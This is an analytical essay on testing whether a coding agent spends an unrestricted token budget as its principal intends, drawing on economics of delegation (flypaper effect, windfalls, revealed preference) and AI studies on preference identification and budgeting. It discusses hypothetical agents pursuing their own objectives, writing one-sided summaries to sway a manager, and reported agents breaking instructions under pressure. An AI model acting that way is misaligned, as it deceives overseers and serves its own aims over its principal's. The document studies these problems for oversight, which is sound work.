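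### A windfall in a simulated town

Researchers have given randomly chosen AI agents extra money, though without an earmark. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a town modelled on the lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal. A hundred agents, each run by a language model, worked shifts and bought goods, and some owned businesses. The simulation advanced one simulated hour at a time and recorded every payment.

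In nine runs of two simulated weeks each, Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 Nepalese rupees each to 20 of the 100 agents, chosen at random, at step 24. The recipients kept almost all of it. After 311 more steps, or about 13 days, the wealth gap between them and the other agents was still 96.7% of the transfer, which implies they had spent 3.3%. In the purchase records, recipients bought goods worth 2,096 rupees on average after the transfer and the other agents 1,896, a difference of 200 rupees, or 4.0% of the transfer. Neither estimate of spending was distinguishable from zero. The researchers note that human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

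The agents' low spending may reflect the experiment's setup rather than natural thrift. The agents had a fixed set of 19 actions, and the only ways to spend money that the researchers mention are buying food and paying other agents. Two weeks may also have been too short, since the ranking of agents by wealth changed much more in a 26-week run without transfers. All the transfer runs used the same language model. When Regmi and colleagues replaced it in other runs, every outcome they compared changed, so agents with a different model might have spent more of the windfall.

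The transfer doesn't test an earmark, because recipients could spend it on anything and nobody received an equal sum for a designated purpose. At best, it provides a value for bY, and that value is for purchases in general, not for the designated purpose. If bY is 0.04, an earmarked transfer could have raised designated spending by anywhere from 4% to 100% of its value, so fungibility could be anywhere from 1 to 0.

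If Regmi and colleagues had handed out 5,000 rupees in food vouchers instead, the earmark would have been large enough to bind, because the agents without a transfer bought goods worth only 1,896 rupees over the period. The theory would then predict that recipients spend the full 5,000 on food, but only because it assumes that they use the whole grant. Agents with no use for that much food might have left most of the vouchers unspent. A company should therefore record unspent tokens separately for each group. If it looked only at test spending, it might mistake an agent that ignored the grant for one that used it and cut its own spending on tests by the same amount.

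If changing the model matters as much as it did in the simulated town, results for one agent may be of little use in predicting what another will do. The company would do best to run its comparison on the model that will receive the real grant, with the same instructions and tools.

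## Separate what the principal wants from what the agent pursues

Given 2.0 million unrestricted tokens, copies of the coding agent spent 30% of them on tests. Repeating the experiment would measure that share more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the agent was spending the tokens as the company would. The agent may have recognized that most of the tokens were more useful for other work, or its training may have left it with a preference for building features.

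A little algebra shows what is missing. Suppose the principal would put a share β of any extra tokens into tests, while the agent's own objective, if it has one, calls for a share γ. If the agent gives a weight w to the principal's wishes and the rest to its own objective, the share it puts into tests is

α = wβ + (1 − w)γ.

The experiment gives α = 0.30. A perfectly faithful agent (w = 1) would choose this for a principal who wants 0.30. So would an agent that gave equal weight to a principal who wants 0.50 and to its own objective, which calls for 0.10. More runs would only measure α again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would have produced the same observations. Here, the agent's spending alone can't distinguish the faithful agent from the other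 one.

The company needs another way to learn β, and it can do this by changing who controls the tokens. If the principal and the agent each decide how to spend the same tokens, while prices, total resources and the principal's preferences stay the same, the difference between their choices is β − α. A nonzero difference that remains after close checking is evidence that the agent isn't simply doing what the principal would do. A difference of zero wouldn't prove loyalty, because an agent whose own objective happened to match the principal's would also produce it.

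### A grant to the town or income for its residents

Economists have run this comparison on governments for more than fifty years. Inman (2008), in *The Flypaper Effect*, sets out the theory with a town whose government acts as a faithful agent for a representative resident. The resident has an income I, and the town receives a grant of z dollars per resident. Because the town can use the grant to cut taxes, it is worth hz to the resident, where h is the resident's tax base divided by the town's average. The resident's full income is therefore

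Y = I + hz.

Suppose the resident wants the town to spend m dollars more on public services for each extra dollar of full income. An extra dollar of private income should raise public spending by m dollars. An extra dollar of grant should raise it by hm dollars, where h is a little below 1 because the representative resident usually has a smaller tax base than the average. With m = 0.05 and h = 0.8, a faithful government would spend 4 cents of each grant dollar on public services and return the other 96 through lower taxes.

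Governments don't appear to do this. *The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) puts the predicted increase in a US state's spending at 5–10% of an unconditional federal grant, but many studies found much more, and some found nearly 100%. Similarly, in Inman's summary of the literature, a dollar of private income raises public spending by 2 to 5 cents, while a dollar of grants raises it by 30 cents to a dollar. The economist Arthur Okun called this the flypaper effect because the money seemed to stick where it landed.

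Inman reviews four explanations for the gap (faulty data, faulty econometrics, residents' perceptions and politics). Under several versions of them, officials would not have been disloyally keeping money that residents wanted back.

The data explanation is that researchers mistook matching grants for lump-sum grants. A matching grant makes public services cheaper, so residents would want more of them, and a government that followed their wishes would look extravagant to a researcher who misclassified the grant. However, the effect remains in studies that classify the grants correctly.

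The econometric explanation is that the estimates are biased. For example, residents with higher incomes may volunteer more, which would let their town buy less help and make the effect of income look too small. Inman responds that state and local spending in the United States was at most 15% of income between 1970 and 2008, so an extra dollar of income can raise that spending by at most 15 cents if residents' demand for public services grows no faster than their income. Most estimates for an extra dollar of grants are higher.

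Grants could also appear to raise spending more than they do, if they tend to go to places that were about to spend more anyway. Several researchers have therefore studied grants that changed for reasons unrelated to local plans. In Gordon's study of school grants, the extra spending disappeared within three years, but other studies found lasting effects. Ladd found that US states spent 40 cents of each dollar of unexpected revenue from a 1986 federal tax reform, whereas their spending rose by 3 cents for each extra dollar of residents' income. Swedish municipalities received extra aid if they had lost more than 2% of their population through migration over ten years, and Dahlberg and colleagues found that those just past the threshold spent all of it and gave no tax relief. Singhal found that states put 20 cents of each dollar from a legal settlement with the tobacco industry into tobacco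 control, and almost nothing from extra private income. Singhal's result is weak evidence of disloyalty, since voters may well have thought that tobacco money should pay for tobacco control.

Residents' perceptions could explain the gap in three ways. Residents might mistake a grant for a fall in the price of public services and ask for more of them, but two studies found that spending didn't respond as this theory requires. They might not know about the grant, which would let officials who want large budgets spend all of it. Data from Oregon school districts fit that account. In New York, districts with more than 20,000 students also spent the full amount, while smaller districts treated grants about the same as residents' income. Hines and Thaler suggest a third explanation, that residents keep separate mental accounts for public and private money. Officials who spent the whole grant would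 then be doing what residents wanted. Inman rejects a strict version of this idea, presumably because residents of small districts should have mental accounts too.

Inman finds politics the most promising explanation of the flypaper effect. Residents can't write a contract that covers everything their officials might do, and this problem is probably worse in large governments, where the effect also seems strongest. This explanation implies that officials are disloyal, or at least weakly controlled. But the political account also includes bargaining over who gets the grants. Places that value a service most will offer the most to get grants for it, so they receive larger grants and also spend more. In a simple estimate from Knight's study of highway grants, states spent the whole of each grant dollar on highways. Knight then used differences in grants that came from how long a state's legislators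 had served and whether they belonged to the majority party, neither of which should affect how much residents want roads. The new estimate ruled out the full effect, but not a partial one.

The evidence for disloyalty is therefore strongest in large governments, where residents have the least control, and weak where a grant came with conditions or went to places that already wanted to spend. The test also assumes a "representative resident", so a government that faithfully served a different group of voters would fail it too, and better data wouldn't fix this. A company has the same problem if its finance director and its head of engineering want different things from the coding agent. It has to decide whose choice counts as the principal's before it compares anything.

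### Child benefit and legal windfalls

Two other designs shift control of money in settings with different alternative explanations. *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (Lundberg, Pollak and Wales, 1997) uses a British reform of the late 1970s that replaced a tax allowance for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a child benefit paid to mothers. After the reform, families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. The reform should have made no difference if couples pooled their money and spent it according to a single set of preferences.

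The design assumes that the reform affected spending only by changing who received the money. This assumption would fail if families' total income, the relative prices of clothes or the parents' tastes changed at the same time in ways that produced the same pattern, as a new fashion in women's clothes could. Childless couples offer a check, because they received no benefit but would have followed the fashion. Since neither parent is the other's agent, the study can show that control of the money affects spending, but not that anyone was disloyal.

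Managers are supposed to act for shareholders. *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) looked at eleven firms that had won or settled lawsuits. It assumes that the award brought in cash without changing what was worth investing in. Shareholders of a firm with no better projects than before would generally want the money paid out to them. The managers mostly didn't do that, and the study concludes that they were trying to keep their firms independent and themselves in charge. Eleven firms is a small sample, and the assumption doesn't fit every lawsuit. Winning a patent case, for example, can also shut out a competitor, which would make it sensible to invest more.

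| Design | Who gets control | What must stay the same | What could break the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants and private income | Officials instead of residents | The price of public services and residents' demand for them | Matching grants, or grants to places that already planned to spend more |
| UK child benefit | Mothers instead of fathers | Family income, relative prices and tastes | A change in fashion or clothing prices |
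| Legal windfalls | Managers, over cash that shareholders could have had | The firm's investment opportunities | A verdict that also makes the firm's business more profitable |

### Letting the manager spend the tokens

The company can shift control deliberately instead of waiting for a reform or a lawsuit. Suppose an engineering manager decides for the company what counts as a good use of tokens. In some runs, the agent receives 2.0 million unrestricted tokens. In others, the manager controls those tokens and assigns the agent tasks until they run out. When the manager controls them, the scheduling software keeps the agent's own budget at 3.0 million tokens for tests and 7.0 million for other work, so that the agent can't undo her choice by moving its own tokens.

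The agent puts 0.30 into tests and the manager puts in 0.50. This looks like a small flypaper effect, but the difference could also come from the agent having read the code when the manager hasn't. She may not know that many of the remaining tests would repeat old ones, or that the payment code needs urgent work. So the company adds a third condition, in which she sees the agent's information before she decides, and she chooses 0.40.

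| Who decides | Share put into tests | Tokens put into tests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 0.30 | 0.6 million |
| The manager, with her own information | 0.50 | 1.0 million |
| The manager, with the agent's information | 0.40 | 0.8 million |

Half of the original gap of 0.20 was therefore information. The manager would have moved that 0.10 herself if she had known what the agent knew. The other 0.10, or 0.2 million tokens, remains. The manager's informed choice also gives the company its first estimate of intended use, which for this unrestricted grant is 0.8 million tokens for tests. (The company's earlier target of 5.0 million belonged to a grant that it had already decided to spend on testing, whereas here the manager may spend the tokens on anything.)

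The remaining 0.10 could come from a different objective or from poor budgeting, and no record of behaviour can separate the two without further assumptions. Even if we rule out mistakes, α and β don't determine how much weight the agent gives the manager's wishes. With β = 0.40 and α = 0.30, the agent might give those wishes no weight and want 0.30 itself, or give them half the weight and want 0.20 itself.

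Several things could spoil the comparison. If the manager's tasks ran on a cheaper model than the agent's, she could run more tests with her tokens and would therefore face a different price, as residents do under a matching grant. Her preferences might also change if a serious fault reached customers between the two conditions. She may also have chosen 0.50 only because an even split is an easy answer with two options.

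The greatest risk is in how she gets the agent's information. If the agent writes the summary, it can choose what to include, and a one-sided summary could move her from 0.50 to 0.40 without good reason. The company would then mistake persuasion for information. Showing her records produced by other software is safer, such as which parts of the code the tests cover and how many faults recent tests found. But if the records lack something important that the agent has noticed, part of the remaining 0.10 may still come from information she doesn't have.

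Measuring a gap this small takes many runs. If test spending has a standard deviation of 0.8 million tokens per run, as before, detecting a difference of 0.2 million takes 16 × 0.64/0.04, or 256 runs per group. The company could instead collect logged moments when the agent chose its next task and ask the manager to choose from the same options. If the tasks are of similar size and each choice is between a test and other work, distinguishing a 40% share for tests from a 30% share takes about 16 × 0.35 × 0.65/0.10², or 364 choices each from the agent and the manager. At a minute per choice, the manager would need about six hours.

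*Value Leakage* (2026) reports an experiment that shifted control in roughly this way with AI agents. Researchers told language models to send money to a recipient with a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Every model tried more times for some recipients than for others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried most often when they could pick the recipient, even though the researchers had also tested those recipients as assigned targets. Effort therefore seems to have depended on who chose the recipient as well as on who the recipient was. However, the two instructions also differed in wording, and a model that is free to choose might see the task as more open-ended.

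### Learning the manager's preferences

If the manager decided everything herself, she wouldn't need an agent. So she has to convey her preferences in a form the agent can apply to new decisions, and the obvious ways are to write them down or to let the agent see her past choices.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared how well people's earlier choices and their written instructions predict their later choices. Each of 267 people in the United States chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and then made 13 new choices. Ellis and Huang gave the earlier choices to one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and the instructions to another, and counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted correctly. Participants could win money based on what the agents chose for them, so they had a reason to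 write useful instructions.

| What the model received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI model wrote from those choices | 73% |

Choices improved on the uninformed guess by nine percentage points, and written instructions by only six. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, reached 75%, so there was probably not much more to learn from them. Two informative choices were enough to match the written instructions, but two easy ones, where one lottery was plainly better, got the model only to 68%. The manager would likewise teach an agent little by choosing an urgent payment repair over a cosmetic change, and more by choosing between two tasks that she finds hard to rank.

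The instructions seem to fall short because of how people write them. People's own instructions averaged 239 characters, while the AI-written ones averaged 1,546 and did about as well as the choices. People whose choices departed more often from the standard theory of rational choice under risk gained most from showing their choices instead of stating their preferences. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences are more complex and harder to put into words.

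The better method varied by person. Choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and both worked equally well for the rest. People were poor at telling which method suited them. Among those who did better with one agent than the other, 56% picked the better agent to act for them, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. A manager's confidence in her written instructions is therefore a bad reason to rely on them. She can instead hold back some of her past decisions and see which method predicts them better.

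She could also give the agent both, but the two will sometimes conflict, and models resolve the conflict differently. Where the predictions disagreed, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

The result may not apply directly to budgets. The participants chose between lotteries with stated odds, while a manager dividing tokens faces options that are less clearly described. *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) also reports a difference in the opposite direction. Models dividing a budget among public projects did slightly better with preferences inferred from text than with preferences in a structured form. On a scale of how much the chosen projects were worth to the voters, the text-based method averaged 0.695 and the alternatives 0.673 and 0.676.

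Past choices also reflect what the manager knew when she made them. An agent that learned from her old decisions would aim for 0.50, because she made them without the information the agent has. To teach it the 0.40 she wants on reflection, the company should use decisions she made after seeing the agent's records.

One shortcut is to ask a language model what the manager would want. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates agree with each other. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked them about flights, apartments and hotels. The models estimated how much the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another.

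The answers should be consistent. Suppose a model estimates that the manager would spend at most 60,000 tokens on a test of the payment code and 40,000 on a test of the search page. The payment test is then worth 20,000 tokens more to her. If the model estimates the difference at 45,000 when asked directly, no single set of values can produce all three answers. Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind, especially between answers to the two types of question. Averaging repeated answers doesn't help, because the averages are also inconsistent.

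The inconsistency means that the company could get a different β by rephrasing the question. It doesn't show which answer is wrong, and a consistent model could still misjudge the manager. If the company uses such estimates at all, it should fix one form of question in advance and check the answers against choices the manager has made. It should also avoid asking the model that runs the agent, which might assume that she shares its preference for features.

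### What consistent choices show

Besides studying the manager, the company could try to infer the agent's objective from patterns in its choices. Economists have a standard test of whether such an objective exists, the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). The agent's choices fail the test if they contradict each other.

Suppose a change of tools between May and June reverses which takes more tokens, tests or small features. The agent spends its 10.0 million tokens as follows.

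| Month | Tokens per test | Tokens per feature | Tests written | Features built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 20,000 | 40,000 | 100 | 200 |
| June | 40,000 | 20,000 | 200 | 100 |

In May, the agent could have had June's combination of 200 tests and 100 features for 8.0 million tokens, with 2.0 million left over, so it must have preferred what it chose. In June, it could have had May's combination for 8.0 million, but it chose June's. No fixed objective that values both tests and features can explain both months. GARP rules out contradictions like this one, including those that appear only across a longer chain of choices. Conversely, by Afriat's theorem, if a set of choices contains no such contradiction, some stable objective would explain all of them.

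Real choices often contain small contradictions, so researchers also measure how serious they are. A common index is the fraction to which every budget would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. It is 1 for an agent with no contradictions and 0.80 in the example, because each rejected combination cost 80% of the budget.

An agent can pass the test while pursuing an objective that isn't its principal's. An agent that wrote 200 tests and 150 features in May, then 150 tests and 200 features in June, would score 1. An agent that wrote only 50 tests each month and spent the rest of its resources on features would also score 1, because its choices are just as consistent, but it would be of little use to a manager who wanted better-tested code.

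Failing the test doesn't prove disloyalty either. The agent might have learned in June that the tests were finding serious faults, or the manager might have changed her priorities. The test also requires prices to vary. If the agent always gives up one token of other work for each token of testing, and only the budget's size changes, no two choices that use the whole budget can contradict each other. The company could vary prices by covering a different share of each test token in different runs, as in a matching grant.

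Language models can do very well on such tests. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average when it divided budgets in four domains, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. Those tasks involved only two goods and few budgets, and later work found that assigning a model a role, such as "economist", made its choices substantially less consistent. Rawat regards such tests on language models as diagnostics and doesn't think passing them proves that a model has a stable objective.

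Newer models also choose consistently in simpler tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains, then fitted one ranking per model in each domain. The rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them.

A stable pattern can also differ plainly from the principal's. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), four commercial models divided the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. For both countries, all four gave far less to pensions than the real budgets do, and much more to housing and employment. The models' agreement doesn't show that anyone wants this allocation, though the difference from the real budgets doesn't prove the models wrong either, since a country's budget may not be what its citizens would choose. The result supports the warning in *The Innate Economic Preferences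 of Language Models* (2026) that whoever delegates an allocation to a model also gives authority to the model's own preferences.

### Agents' words and their choices

The evidence on language models gives the company little reason to trust what the agent says it is trying to achieve, although relying on the agent's answer would save a lot of work.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) measured models' preferences with 15 standard instruments from behavioural economics, which ask for choices that isolate one concern at a time, such as fairness or the environment. The models then played three games in which those concerns conflicted with the models' own payoffs: contributing to a shared fund, avoiding a collective loss and using a common resource. Preferences measured in the separate tasks didn't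 consistently predict play, while a description fitted to one game had some success in predicting the others. For the coding agent, this suggests that a record of how it divided tokens under pressure is more useful than its answers to a questionnaire.

A company learns even less from simple declarations of commitment. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every agent expressed a strong commitment to its instructions when asked beforehand. In the baseline runs, between 2.9% and 6.2% then broke them under pressure, depending on the model. Because all the agents had given the same assurance, it couldn't help anyone predict which ones would break their instructions. The researchers suggest that more specific questions might work better.

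An agent's reasoning can mislead in a similar way. The shopping agents in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) had instructions to respect a value such as sustainability. In their reasoning, they named the value, looked for signs of it on the page and discussed the trade-offs, but then they tended to choose whatever was convenient and easy to justify. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have overestimated how faithfully the agents followed their instructions.

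Some of the reported gaps between models' stated principles and their choices depend on how researchers pose the questions. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked three models about general principles and then about specific cases, and found that small changes to a case often reversed the choice. But one general question asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, while the specific case asked the model to choose between two candidates in the role of a named person. A model could give one answer about people in general and make a different choice as that person without contradicting itself.

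Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *Mind the Gap* by comparing how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in moral dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the two rankings often agreed poorly. Agreement improved markedly when the models could answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few definite choices remained. A company that forces its agent to say whether it prefers tests or features may therefore record a preference the agent doesn't have, and later accuse the agent of acting against that preference.

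When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's ranking of its stated values into its instructions before the dilemmas, agreement fell at least as often as it rose. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak link between reported values and actions in both people and language models, so the manager's description of her own priorities deserves a similar check.

If the agent's words are poor evidence, the manager's words might still affect the agent. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) compared persuasion with a change in the agent's resources, using 60 tasks with answers that software could check. Half of the 240 runs included a message telling the agent that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. Separately, half of the runs used a small model with one attempt and up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In the other half, the more valuable tasks went to a larger model with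 up to 3,000 tokens, and any task got a second attempt if a check found a mistake.

| | Plain instructions | Persuasive message |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one attempt | 90.0% of tasks solved | 86.7% |
| More resources and checking | 100% | 100% |

The message made no detectable difference (90.0% versus 86.7%, a gap of two tasks; p = 0.62), though the sample is small. Under plain instructions, the extra resources solved six more tasks out of 60 (p = 0.032), at 4.8 times the cost. All six were scheduling problems, because the small model had already solved everything else. The runs with more resources combined a larger model, a larger budget, checking and a second attempt, so the experiment can't show which of these helped.

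Su contrasts what a principal says to an agent with what she gives it, so the study doesn't measure whether the agents shared her aims. The agents did report their results honestly, with one false claim of success in 240 runs. That is encouraging for short tasks that software checks immediately, but the coding agent decides which work to take on over a whole month, and nobody checks most of those decisions.

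## Tell a different objective from poor budgeting

After seeing the agent's records, the engineering manager would put 0.40 of the unrestricted tokens into tests, but the coding agent puts in 0.30. Its objective may give tests less weight than she does. Or it may aim for the same split but budget poorly, for instance by repeatedly underestimating how many tokens features will take, which leaves too few for tests. Better estimates of token use would fix the second problem but not the first.

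### One record of spending, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the difficulty in a simple form. They wanted to know whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any agent. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent values it. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which is a rule for what to do in every situation:

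p(R) = π.

The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its mistakes. An observer sees only π, and for any reward function, some planner turns it into π. This is true because p can be a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

The coding agent might therefore be aiming for 0.30 and planning perfectly, or aiming for 0.40 and falling short. Its goal might even be the opposite of the company's, and it might plan so badly that it always picks the action that serves that goal least. More observations can't rule out any of these explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

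Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the failed saboteur isn't needlessly complicated, though most people would reject it on those grounds. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour also generate it, so together they can't be much simpler than the agent's policy, π. But three absurd explanations are hardly more complex than π. In the first, the agent values nothing and its planner follows π. In the second, the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the highest reward. In the third, the agent gets a reward of −1 for following π and 0 for anything else, and its planner picks the lowest reward.

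Each of these adds only a few lines of code to a description of π. The true explanation probably adds more, because it must specify how biased the agent is and in which situations. A preference for simplicity would then favour the absurd explanations. The failed saboteur is also about as simple as the loyal agent, since they differ by only two minus signs.

Other measures of complexity don't help much. Counting running time as well as length leaves the absurd explanations about as good as before. Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function alone doesn't help at all, because one of the two is already trivial in each absurd explanation. Requiring both to be similarly complex would exclude all three absurd explanations, but someone could build new ones by using one of the three in some situations and another in the rest.

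One reply is that if a planner and a reward function really did produce the behaviour, the shortest description of the behaviour may include them, which would make the true explanation one of the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann have only informal arguments against this, such as people's disagreements about what counts as rational. But even if the reply is right, the absurd explanations are still among the simplest too.

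Another objection is that the argument would also apply to physics. Physicists could divide what they observe into laws and initial conditions in absurd ways, yet simplicity seems to serve them well. However, physicists can often settle for good predictions, which an absurd division would also provide, while the company needs to separate the agent's objective from its budgeting ability. A third objection is that some agents have no reward function to find. A language model's "objective" may be just a convenient summary of what it tends to do, in which case the company can only ask whether the model's spending responds to circumstances as it would if the model had a goal.

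People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they reason, assumptions that no one could learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think a few simple ones might be enough to tell goals from mistakes.

They illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds four tens, and Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants money, she has judged from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has judged from his manner that he probably can. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Reading the algorithm Alice follows might show whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, provided its parts meant what they seemed to mean.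 In practice, we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. She can't misjudge his hand then, so her choice reveals her goal, assuming the goal hasn't changed.

### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Even if the company assumes that the agent plans well, its behaviour doesn't reveal a unique reward function. This is a familiar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogue changes to a reward function that leave the best behaviour the same. One is doubling every reward, and another is replacing a reward that depends on chance with its average. If half of all tests find a fault, a reward of 10 for each fault found leads to the same choices as a reward of 5 for each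 test. A third change, potential shaping, adds a bonus for reaching a state and takes it back when the agent leaves.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits leads to the same decision. A company that only wants to forecast next month's split under the same conditions can use any of them. But if it wants to know what the agent would do with different tools or a different kind of project, it may need the right one.

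Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which reward functions fit. They consider an agent that chooses better options more often than worse ones, but not always. If π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, the reward f(s,a) must have the form

f(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Here λ measures how random the agent's choices are, γ is the weight it puts on the next step compared with the present one, and T(s′|s,a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and v(s) is the total value the agent expects from state s onwards. Any v gives a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour, so an observer can't tell from the behaviour whether the agent likes an action or likes where it leads.

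Suppose each decision of the coding agent is between writing a test, which leaves the code better tested, and building a feature, which leaves it with more features. Let d be the immediate reward of a test minus that of a feature. Let k be the value of starting the next task with better-tested code, minus the value of starting it with the extra feature. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9,

ln(share of tests / share of features) = d + 0.9k.

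If 30% of its choices are tests, the left side is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. Many combinations of d and k add up to that, and the table gives three.

| What the agent values | d | k | Tests in ordinary work | Tests when the code is discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building features | −0.85 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Building features, and having well-tested code later | −2.65 | 2 | 30% | 7% |
| Writing tests, and having more features later | 0.95 | −2 | 30% | 72% |

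In the last column, the company discards the agent's code after each task and restores the same starting copy. The agent's choice then has no effect on its next task, so the share of tests no longer depends on k, only on d. The three agents, which looked identical in ordinary work, now behave very differently.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward function, up to an added constant, if they differ enough. Changing how much the agent cares about the future can also work. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes when this fails. If potential shaping can turn the true reward function into the same false one in both environments, using a different bonus in each, the false one fits all the data. For example, the company would learn nothing new by moving the coding agent to a faster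 computer if tests and features still had the same consequences.

Environments that differ only slightly also make the inferred reward unreliable, because small errors in measuring behaviour become large errors in the inferred reward. If the company discarded the code after a random tenth of tasks instead of after every task, the same errors in measuring the agent's choices would distort the company's estimate of k about ten times as much.

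This assumes that the company knows how the agent plans. If the agent didn't understand that its code would be discarded, it would keep choosing tests 30% of the time, and the company would wrongly place it in the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that adding environments won't necessarily resolve ambiguity that comes from unknown planning mistakes, so the company has to find out separately what mistakes the agent makes.

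### How badly agents budget

Current agents make many budgeting mistakes on tasks that offer no obvious rival goal. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language-model agents on 304 tasks, each with a budget and a price for every action. A keyword search costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a wider web search 70, calling a research agent for a deeper search 260, and asking a human 520.

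The tasks call for opposite decisions. In 115 of them, the agent can find the answer only by paying for deep research. In 72, an ordinary search finds it, so deep research is a waste. In another 107, the agent must decide whether a question needs an expensive model or a cheap one will do. The last ten rest on a false premise, and the agent should look at the evidence and then decline to answer. To count as a strict success, the agent must respond correctly, look at the evidence where the task requires it, and stay within the budget.

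The three agents that called the priced tools directly achieved strict success on only 3.9% to 24.0% of tasks. The other four worked in a coding workspace and succeeded on 53.9% to 65.1%, but Wu and colleagues didn't recover which priced actions those four agents chose, so we can't tell much from their results about how economically they spent.

An overall success rate can overstate the ability of an agent that always does the same thing. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the tasks into a group of 222 that mostly call for the option that uses more resources and a group of 82 that call for restraint, and score each agent by the lower of its two success rates. For comparison, they also ran simple scripts that received the right answer as soon as they reached a step that would reveal it, so only their spending decisions could make them fail.

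| | Expensive option mostly needed | Restraint needed | All tasks | Score (worse group) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that always pays for more | 100% | 12% | 76.3% | 12.2% |
| Sonnet | 30% | 7% | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 6% | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The script that always pays looks good overall because most tasks belong to the group that rewards paying. Its score of 12.2% shows that it doesn't stop when it should. An agent that always saved would do badly on the tasks that reward paying. Only an agent that adapts its spending to the task can score well on both groups.

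Wu and colleagues also varied the budget. On the 115 tasks that require deep research, the necessary steps use about 322 units. GPT-5.4 never used deep research with a budget of 202 units, which was too small for it. With 370 units it did so once, and with 644 it did so three times, or in 3% of the tasks. In most runs it called no tools.

On the 72 tasks that need only a cheap search, all three agents spent more as the budget grew. Gemini bought unnecessary deep research in 1.4% of runs with the two smaller budgets and in 19.4% with the largest. Failing to judge whether the evidence was sufficient would explain both GPT-5.4's spending and Gemini's, though someone who saw only the spending might conclude that GPT-5.4 was aiming to hoard units and Gemini was aiming to use expensive tools. Neither agent had anything to gain from doing so.

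Each agent had only one attempt per task and budget, and another language model graded most answers. A human checked 96 of the grades and disagreed with eight, all for answers the model had wrongly accepted, so the true success rates may be even lower. Newer models may budget better, so the company has good reason to test its own agent.

Wu and colleagues distinguish three errors that the company could look for in the coding agent's records. A selection error is choosing the wrong kind of action, such as adding another feature when a test was worth more. An execution error is doing the right kind of action badly, such as writing a test that can't fail. A budget error is getting the right result but spending too much on it. Selection errors directly change the split between tests and features, while budget errors change it only if they are more common in one kind of work.

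Coding agents also have trouble predicting how many tokens their work will take. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models attempt 500 real programming problems four times each. Runs on the same problem differed by as much as 30 times in total tokens, although the longest of the four typically used about twice as many as the shortest. Using more tokens didn't reliably improve accuracy, which rose a little from the shortest run to the next and then levelled off. In the longer runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

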